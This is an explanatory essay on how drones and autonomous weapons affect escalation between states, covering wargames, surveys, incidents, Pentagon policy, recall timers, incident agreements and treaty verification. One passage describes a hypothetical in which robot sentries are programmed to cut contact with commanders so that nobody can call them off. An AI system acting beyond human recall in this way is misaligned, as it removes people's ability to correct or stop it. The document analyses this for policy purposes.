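In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) begins with these two cases. They involved the same two governments, but a drone can also be easier to disown than a crewed jet. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg needed a crisis he could repeat, changing only whether the aircraft had a crew.

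He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in a US ally's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

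All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Of the drone teams, one moved its later flights further from the border, and another wanted fighter escorts and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Although there were only seven teams, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a clean split. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed aircraft to exactly those three would be about 3 percent, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

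Note-takers recorded that people who had lost a drone made jokes, and one asked where to "bury the survivors". His team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Several drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, perhaps on aircraft with crews. They chose patrols and protests because they thought an airstrike would kill Katunians and provoke a reply. The teams that had lost a crew also worried about escalation, and one limited its response to a single missile site.

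No American had died in the drone games, but four had in the others, so the games can't show whether people were reacting to the deaths or to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers and varied whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

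The participants were Americans advising a commander, and Katunia had no chance to respond. A president, who has to consider voters, might decide differently, and so might another country's officers. A 2016 Center for a New American Security survey helps with both problems. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports that 64 percent of 259 Americans recruited online would shoot down the next enemy aircraft to enter a disputed area if the enemy had shot down one of their crewed aircraft, while 23 percent would if they had lost a drone. A separate group of 656 respondents, many with military or drone experience, gave very similar answers.

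The 263 Indian respondents were much readier than the Americans to escalate over a drone, and the difference in their willingness to escalate over a lost drone and a lost crew was not statistically significant. The survey's designers suspect that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians more used to clashes across a border. Neither sample represents its country, but the result suggests that American restraint may not be universal. Among all respondents, people who had served in the military were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone.

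### Why machines may cause more incidents

The survey also asked about earlier steps in a crisis. About 52 percent of the Americans would send a drone into disputed airspace where it had an even chance of being shot down, roughly ten points more than would send a crewed aircraft. There, 72 percent would shoot down an enemy drone, compared with 45 percent for a crewed enemy aircraft. So although the respondents were more forgiving of the loss of a drone, their choices would also lead to more drones being lost.

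Economists call this moral hazard, when people take more risks because they do not bear the consequences. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that moral hazard makes unmanned systems escalatory even though governments react less strongly to losing them. Lin-Greenberg accepts the premise, and in a further wargame he found that leaders were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation.

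Experienced officers may not notice how differently they treat unmanned aircraft. For CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* (2018), researchers discussed four scenarios with current and former operators and policymakers. Most said at first that they would use crewed and unmanned aircraft in the same way and retaliate equally for an attack on either. American policy implies the same. But as the discussion went on, they began to treat the two differently. For example, they largely agreed that a naval commander would be more likely to fire at an approaching drone than at an approaching crewed aircraft.

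One practical reason is that a fighter pilot can warn off another pilot by flying alongside, but a drone's operator is in no danger and may not even see the fighter. That leaves the commander with few choices between ignoring the drone and shooting it down.

American flying hours suggest that drones add missions instead of replacing crewed ones. CSIS reports that US intelligence and surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in fiscal year 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed aircraft stayed roughly constant. Those years included long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the enemy could rarely shoot down a drone, so the rise does not mean nine times as many confrontations between states.

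Whether more missions lead to more wars is harder to establish. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. But the dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that robots had no significant effect on support for a military intervention. In the one scenario tested, this is evidence against the idea that voters will back a war because machines would fight it.

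### Five incidents

In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States protested and demanded it back, and China returned it within a week. Leys contrasts the muted public reaction with the outcry in January 2016, when Iran detained ten American sailors. Iran held the sailors for less than a day, so the length of the detention cannot explain the difference.

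Iran's shootdown of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million, came much closer to starting a war on 20 June 2019. President Trump ordered strikes on Iran, then cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, according to The Forge. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said afterwards, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a wider war, because the aircraft was a drone.

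Trump's account complicates that conclusion. He knew that the drone had no crew when he ordered the strikes. He said he stopped them after hearing that they might kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The lack of a crew therefore did not prevent the order, but it gave him a reason to cancel it once he knew how many Iranians might die. According to The Forge, Iran misjudged by treating a drone as a safe target. But Iran destroyed a very expensive aircraft and was not bombed for it, so its leaders may have concluded that they had judged correctly.

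On 14 March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, and one of them struck it. The United States lost the drone, summoned the Russian ambassador and released a video of the encounter, but did not retaliate militarily. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) points out that the Russians' manoeuvres would have broken a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The pilots may have taken risks around an uncrewed aircraft that they would not have taken around a crewed one, although their orders are not public.

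During an attack on Ukraine in September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot down several of them. Poland requested formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank. Russia denied having targeted Poland. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). The two incidents fit well with the survey result above, that people shoot more readily at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. Neither incident led to further fighting between Russia and NATO.

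When India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones in May 2025, their crisis was already violent. On 7 May India bombed sites in Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next few days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. India also said it had knocked out an air-defence system at Lahore. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and they agreed a ceasefire the same day.

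Drones may have let both governments respond for two or three days without risking more pilots. They may also have helped escalate the conflict to the attacks on air bases, because each government had to answer the other's drones. The sequence of events fits either explanation.

In the other four incidents, the side that lost the drone did not fire back. Sceptics say this proves little, since governments may send drones mainly on missions where nobody would fight anyway. Lin-Greenberg replies that states also use them where the stakes are high. China flies drones over contested waters, and the United States has flown them in the Baltic region. But a short list of famous incidents cannot show how often the loss of a drone leads to fighting.

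### When a drone is the attacker

Lin-Greenberg's experiments study governments that have lost a drone. A government that finds an enemy drone in its own airspace faces a different problem, which led to a much larger fight in February 2018.

On 10 February Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel said the drone was armed. Israeli jets then attacked the Syrian air base the drone had taken off from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, whose two pilots ejected safely. Israel responded by attacking 12 Syrian and Iranian targets, most of them near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened, according to The Forge.

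Iran did not retaliate for the loss of its drone, which is consistent with the wargames. CSIS explains that Israel escalated because destroying the drone was not enough to deter Iran from sending another. Because a drone is cheap, its owner can easily accept losing it, so shooting it down is a weak punishment. A defender who wants to stop the flights then has to look for a more valuable target, such as the base or the people who launched the drone.

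Woodhams and Borrie, in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2018), warn that a state that can't tell whether a drone is armed may assume it is. They add that using a drone reduces the danger to the sender's personnel but doesn't remove the danger of retaliation. In July 2018 a Syrian drone entered Israeli airspace by way of Jordan, and Israel struck Syrian army positions.

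### Frequency against severity

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate. Whether drones make the world safer depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of escalating. The expected number of escalations is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. With drones, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, but there are 60 incidents a year. The expected number is then 60 × 0.005 = 0.3 a year, or one about every three years and four months. The total risk rises because there are six times as many incidents, which outweighs each being a quarter as likely to escalate. With 40 drone incidents a year, the total risk would be the same as with crewed aircraft.

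| Case | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft only | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Drones replace crewed aircraft | 60 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Drones fly as well as crewed aircraft | 10 crewed, 60 drone | 2% and 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Drones replace crewed aircraft, but patience runs out | 50, then 10 more | 0.5%, then 2% | 0.45 |

The flying hours reported by CSIS make the third row more realistic than the second for surveillance. The fourth row allows for Lin-Greenberg's caveat that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. After a single loss, one of his teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

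The table treats all escalations as equally harmful. If those that began with a drone did half as much harm on average, the 0.3 in the second row would be equivalent to 0.15, and drones would be the safer choice. But the Israeli case gives reason to doubt that escalations that began with a drone would stay smaller, since piloted jets were in action soon after the drone fell. The calculation also leaves out the crews who would have died in the incidents that never escalated.

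Leys's second invented crisis shows how both numbers could change together. China announces that it will enforce an air defence identification zone over contested islands in the South China Sea, where it expects foreign aircraft to identify themselves. The United States rejects the zone and sends patrols. An American F-35 is flying through the zone with four autonomous escort drones when a Chinese drone begins to harass them. One of the escorts calculates that the Chinese drone is an imminent danger to the F-35. The escort is too close to the F-35 to shoot, so it rams the Chinese drone.

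The two governments accuse each other of recklessness and send more unmanned patrols. Leys thinks they would probably be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, since a destroyed machine leaves no grieving family to make its loss a political disaster. But leaders might not have sent piloted patrols at all, and neither side can know how the other's software will behave the next time their patrols meet. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous.

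A pilot was flying a short distance from that collision, however. If debris had hit the F-35, the United States would have lost an airman in an incident that both sides had treated as one between machines. The absence of a pilot may do less to limit retaliation when an unmanned aircraft escorts a crewed one than when it flies alone.

### Robots in place of soldiers

Sometimes a government wants its rival to expect retaliation. In Leys's third scenario, a report to Congress recommends replacing the American troops on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries, to save money and lives. South Korea would welcome the robots but objects to losing the troops.

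Its objection follows an argument of Schelling's. A few thousand American soldiers in South Korea cannot stop an invasion by themselves, but if they died, an American president could hardly stay out of the war, and North Korea knows this before it attacks. Robots might fight just as well, but their destruction would not put the same pressure on a president. People care less about lost machines, which helps calm an incident over the sea but would make the American promise to defend South Korea less believable.

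Suppose the North would gain 60 by invading if the United States stayed out, and lose 40 if it intervened. If the probability of intervention is p, the North's expected gain is 60(1 − p) − 40p, which is positive when p is below 60 percent. With American soldiers on the border, its leaders might put p at 90 percent and expect to lose 30. If they thought that replacing the soldiers with robots lowered p to 50 percent, they would expect to gain 10. If p fell only to 70 percent, they would still expect to lose 10. The effect of the replacement therefore depends largely on how strongly the North associates American intervention with American deaths.

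South Korea might respond to its own doubts by enlarging its army or building nuclear weapons. Leys considers two ways to prevent this. Commanders could persuade Congress that the robots work only alongside soldiers, although commanders asking for money usually stress what new weapons can do. Alternatively, the United States could program the robots to attack North Korean targets if enough troops crossed the border. The robots would then cut contact with American commanders so that nobody could call them off. That would restore the certainty of a response, but a software fault or a large military exercise could trigger the robots and start a war.

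### From piloted drones to machines that fire by themselves

Nearly all this evidence concerns drones that people fly remotely. The finding about losses should carry over fairly well to autonomous drones, because they have no crew either. If Katunia had shot down a self-flying Predator, the American teams would still have had no crew to recover and little more reason to strike.

But the players would have had no chance to show restraint if the drone had shot first. The Predator in the game was unarmed, and they spent half an hour deciding what response its loss justified. They rejected an attack on the missile site partly because it might kill Katunians. A drone with a delegated reaction like the one at the coastal radar could have attacked the site as soon as the missile battery began to track it. Katunia's government would then have had to decide whether to retaliate for the deaths of its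 soldiers.

An autonomous weapon that kills may provoke a harsher response than a person who does the same. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) surveyed American national security experts about an accident that killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. That counts against the hope that leaders could use a malfunction as an excuse to back down. But the survey measured opinions about an invented accident, and a president who feared a war might still accept the excuse.

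*Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025) reports an experiment in Russia in which 1,103 people read short descriptions of operations involving two states. Participants attributed more responsibility to drones with artificial intelligence than to remotely piloted ones, and the most to human beings. People who blame the machine might place less blame on the government that sent it. The American experts' answers suggest otherwise, but the Russian study did not ask about retaliation, and the two samples have little in common.

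Autonomy may also slow people down. Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants whose AI could make decisions hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence, while those who used AI as an aid behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis. Hesitation could give a government time to learn that an attack was a mistake, but it helps less if the machines have standing orders to keep firing in the meantime.

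## Rules and agreements for keeping fast systems under control

People write the standing orders that keep machines firing while leaders hesitate, so they can also write limits into those orders. An army can set such limits alone, two rivals can agree on how their machines will behave when they meet, and a treaty could prohibit some machines altogether. Each suits a particular danger, and most require giving up some military advantage.

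### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems contains some of the most detailed limits that a major military has published. The 2023 version requires that weapons be designed to complete their engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, explained in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new wording means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

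The clause sets no limit in hours or kilometres. Commanders decide those, so a navy could send a submersible to patrol a whole sea for three months and still comply, if its commander wanted that. The clause would not have stopped the shot at the coastal radar either, because the rules deal with machines that depart from their orders, and in that mission the order was at fault. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and this commander had authorised attacks on radars.

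Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against missiles and other equipment, and since 2023 also if they defend an uncrewed vehicle. Scharre points out that the newer exemption is not limited, as the older one is, to local defence against urgent or massed attacks. The coastal drone's rule about radars might have needed no senior approval if an operator had been watching the drone and could have overridden it.

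The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities, and so leaves out some of the fastest exchanges. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

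The directive apparently did not change in 2025. The White House allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended in early September 2026. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and no replacement appears to have become public since. An unannounced replacement could exist, because the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and Bloomberg revealed it in June. According to that doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

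Congress may write part of the policy into law, which would stop a defence secretary from changing that part by rewriting the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Limits that one force can set alone

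Limits on time and area work partly by reducing the number of objects a machine encounters. In the earlier example, software that fired at 5 percent of harmless boats had a 64 percent chance of firing at least once if it examined 20 of them. If a shorter flight or a smaller patrol area cut the number to 10, the chance would fall to 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A time limit reduces a weapon's usefulness more if the weapon can operate for longer. An attack drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes is unaffected by a 30-minute limit. A machine that waits on the seabed for a month is useful because of that long wait, so a three-day limit would take away most of its value.

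Limits on target type address inadvertent escalation. A rule excluding missile-warning radars would have prevented the most dangerous misunderstanding the coastal drone could cause. But the enemy could then protect an ordinary anti-aircraft battery by making its signals resemble those of a warning radar. The planners would also have to know which radars serve the nuclear forces, and the radars' owner may keep that secret.

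On a covert mission, an order to hold fire by default protects against exposure but occasionally means losing a drone. The earlier calculation suggested that this trade-off is usually worthwhile in a tense peace. Sending an unarmed vehicle is more reliable still, because a software fault cannot make it fire a missile. An enemy who recovers the wreck may also see that it carried no weapon.

A cap on automatic replies, such as the limit of five in the earlier example, is meant to prevent a flash war. But it leaves the last attack unanswered, and an enemy who knew the number could use cheap decoys to trigger all five replies before the real attack. Commanders would probably want to announce that a cap exists but keep its size secret. They would also have to exempt guns that shoot down incoming missiles, since a ship that stopped after five could not shoot down a sixth.

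A physical limit is easier to trust than one set in software. A launcher that holds five missiles cannot fire a sixth until somebody reloads it, whatever its software does, and a foreign inspector can count its tubes.

Inside one force, auditors can check the other limits by reading the code, the mission files and the test results. The directive requires new tests when software changes, and officers must watch for changes in the surroundings that would require further tests. An October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives reason to doubt that the Pentagon has the people for this work. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed 10 officials, each working on one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone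 would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said its requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

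### Recall without a radio link

Commanders can set all these limits before launch, but to recall a machine after launch they need a communications link, and armies want autonomy most where they expect to lose that link. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because the American military may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The White House memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action as needed, which they cannot do with a submersible that is out of contact.

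When the link fails, a machine can carry on, stop attacking or destroy itself. Leys's submersibles carried on, and one of them sank a cruiser after the ceasefire. Suppose they had lost contact on the first day of the war and the ceasefire came after 14 days. A timer that ended their attacks after five days without contact would have spared the cruiser, but the submersibles would have stopped fighting nine days before the war ended. With a 30-day timer, they would have fought throughout the war and then threatened Chinese ships for another 16 days. A 14-day timer would have avoided both problems, but nobody could have known at the start to choose that setting.

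A short timer also helps the enemy. If drones turn back after ten minutes without contact, the enemy can defeat them by jamming their communications for ten minutes. Pixel lock avoids this problem at little risk, because a person has already chosen the target and the drone reaches it within seconds.

Engineers can reduce the conflict but not remove it. The navy might use very low frequency broadcasts to order a hidden vehicle to shoot, and it could use them to order the vehicle to stop. It would have to make the signal hard to fake, or an enemy could recall the whole fleet. It would also have to ensure that an enemy who captured one vehicle could not get the codes for the others. Engineers could also program a vehicle to restrict its targets in steps the longer it goes without contact. After two days it might attack only warships inside a declared combat zone, and after five days only ships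 that were attacking it.

A known timer can also help diplomacy. If Leys's submersibles had carried timers, American officials could have told Beijing when the last one would stop attacking, and the mediators could have written that date into the ceasefire. China would have had to trust Washington about the date, but it could have kept its ships in port until then.

### Rules for rival machines that meet

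An army's limits on its own machines do not restrain the enemy's, but rivals can agree on rules for both. In May 1972, after years in which their warships and aircraft had harassed and sometimes collided with each other, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement, which did not reduce either side's weapons, required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks, for instance by aiming guns at a passing ship. The two navies met regularly to review complaints.

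In 2021 the Center for a New American Security proposed an autonomous incidents agreement on this model. It would set rules of the road for uncrewed craft and a procedure for governments to discuss accidents. No government is known to have opened negotiations on such an agreement.

Some of the 1972 rules would suit machines better than people, because a captain can lose his temper, while a drone ordered to stay 3 kilometres from foreign drones will do so every time unless something breaks. Distance also gives supervisors more time to intervene. In the earlier model, drones 100 metres apart exchange 30 attacks before an officer can order a stop, and drones 3 kilometres apart exchange one.

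The 1972 agreement could rely on a captain's seamanship, but programmers need exact figures, which either side can exploit once both know them. A few fishing boats with cheap drones on deck could push a patrol off its route just by approaching it. The rules would matter mainly in peacetime and in the early days of a crisis, since neither side would keep its distance in a war.

A limit on how close drones may come is practical because neither side would have to see the other's software. Radars and cameras record how close a drone came, whatever its program was meant to do, and officers from both sides could compare recordings at their meetings. The Black Sea collision of 2023 revealed a gap in existing agreements, and governments could start by extending them to uncrewed aircraft.

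### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries give up almost nothing by agreeing to this, since nuclear retaliation gains little from machine speed. The statement is a political commitment without inspections or a definition of human control, and Biden has since left office.

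The statement does not cover warning software, so an officer could still act on a machine's false alarm even if both governments keep to it. Nobody outside a command bunker can check whether the person with the final say has the time and information to refuse. The statement also does not bind Russia, which Horowitz considers the major exception to his expectation that leaders will be cautious.

Most recently, the United States has proposed an AI incident alert system to China. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). American officials did not explain which events would trigger a notice or what information the governments would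 exchange (Calea Europeană's *SUA propun Chinei un mecanism de alertă pentru incidentele de inteligență artificială*). At that point China had not publicly endorsed the idea, and its state news agency had announced no agreement on it (Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

Bessent said that the US and China had established a dialogue on AI and might meet again in about two months. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group suggested that future meetings could cover more sensitive subjects such as AI weapons. The alert system being explored may therefore not cover military machines.

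If it did cover them, it could help after an incident like the loss of the coastal radar. A message within the hour would arrive far too late for an exchange between swarms, but it could reach the radar owner's leaders before they decided how to respond. They would have to believe it, though a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. They would also have to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and said Beijing declined.

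### The case for a ban, and how to check one

Altmann and Sauer want to prevent the swarms from facing each other. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily because much of the technology is software with civilian uses, so an army that fielded them first would soon have to face them. By this argument, a ban would give up a short-lived advantage. Ships could keep their anti-missile guns, which Altmann and Sauer class as automatic rather than autonomous. The army would lose the ability to attack quickly where it has no radio link, which many planners now want most.

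The usual objection to a ban is that nobody could verify compliance. Permitted and banned drones can share the same hardware, so an owner could turn a drone that passed inspection into a banned weapon the next day with a software update. Armies also have a good reason to keep updates easy. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, officials must confirm that programmers can change it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

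Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking attacks as well as weapons. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack so that it could later prove that a person had been in control. The state could seal the record cryptographically by running it through a function that produces a short string of characters, and giving only the string to an international agency. The string reveals practically nothing about the attack, but any change to the record would produce a different string, so the state could not alter the record undetected after being accused.

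An army that made 5,000 drone attacks a day would produce more than 1.8 million records a year. Inspectors could ask to open 100 of them, chosen at random. If no person had selected the target in 2 percent of the attacks, and the records showed this accurately, the inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one such attack (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the share were 0.1 percent, the chance would be under 10 percent.

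A state could falsify its records by having its computers add an operator's approval automatically. Even a real approval may mean little. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that it can be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system produced a recommendation.

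Records also cover only what a state has already done. A state that kept its autonomous mode switched off until the first day of a major war would pass every inspection before then. Sealed records are better suited to another danger, disputes over who caused a clash. In Leys's scenario of a South China Sea war, both machines are destroyed along with their logs. A copy of the logs stored elsewhere might have shown that nobody ordered the shot.

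### What Geneva decided in November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide the next step.

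It ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument, and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

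About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Diplomats told reporters that the conference had cancelled some formal sessions because Russia objected to the procedure, and some observers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention (the Greek outlet InfoCom).

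States have banned weapons by treaty before, including landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might still protect civilians by stigmatizing the weapons and making them harder to buy. It would do little to prevent flash wars if the countries with rival swarms stayed out.

The proposals also differ in which weapons they would cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The swarms Altmann and Sauer describe shoot at each other's drones, so a ban on weapons that target people would not cover them. The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover them if negotiators counted a machine as unpredictable when nobody could foresee how it would interact with an enemy's. Otherwise,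 only the restrictions on the remaining weapons would apply to the swarms.

### Where the three views agree

Few of the strategists have commented on every remedy, so many of the positions in this table follow from their arguments rather than from explicit endorsements.

| Remedy | Speed destabilises | Autonomy can calm | Political choices matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area and targets | For | For, if long patrols remain possible | For, because leaders keep control |
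| Holding fire on covert missions | For | For, because a machine can afford to wait | For |
| Cap on automatic replies | For | For drones, but not for missile defence | For |
| Timer or recall after lost contact | For | Divided, because of jamming | For |
| Incident agreement and notification | For | For | For |
| Human control of nuclear launch | For | For | For |
| More automatic defences and warning software | Wary | Strongly for | Depends on who uses them |
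| Ban on autonomous weapons | Altmann and Sauer for, others doubtful | Against | Doubtful |

People can support the same limit for different reasons. Those who fear a flash war may want a cap on replies because it would slow escalation. Horowitz argues that leaders who dislike losing control over escalation would want such a cap anyway, so a treaty would mostly confirm what sensible governments do.

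Only some of those who fear machine speed are committed to a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre warns about flash wars, but the directive he helped draft prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Under a ban, those who hope that machines will calm crises would lose robots that can be hit without firing back, and perhaps cheap interceptors too, depending on how negotiators defined an autonomous weapon. The political objection is that the governments that feel least secure are the most tempted to automate and would be the last to sign.

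Supporters of a ban can answer that voluntary limits are weakest in a crisis, when they are most needed. An army can remove a cap or lengthen a timer within hours, without telling its rival. Under a treaty, the same change would be a violation, and some officers might refuse to make it. That argument is persuasive for a government whose officers can safely refuse an order, but much less so for one that automated its weapons because it did not trust its officers.
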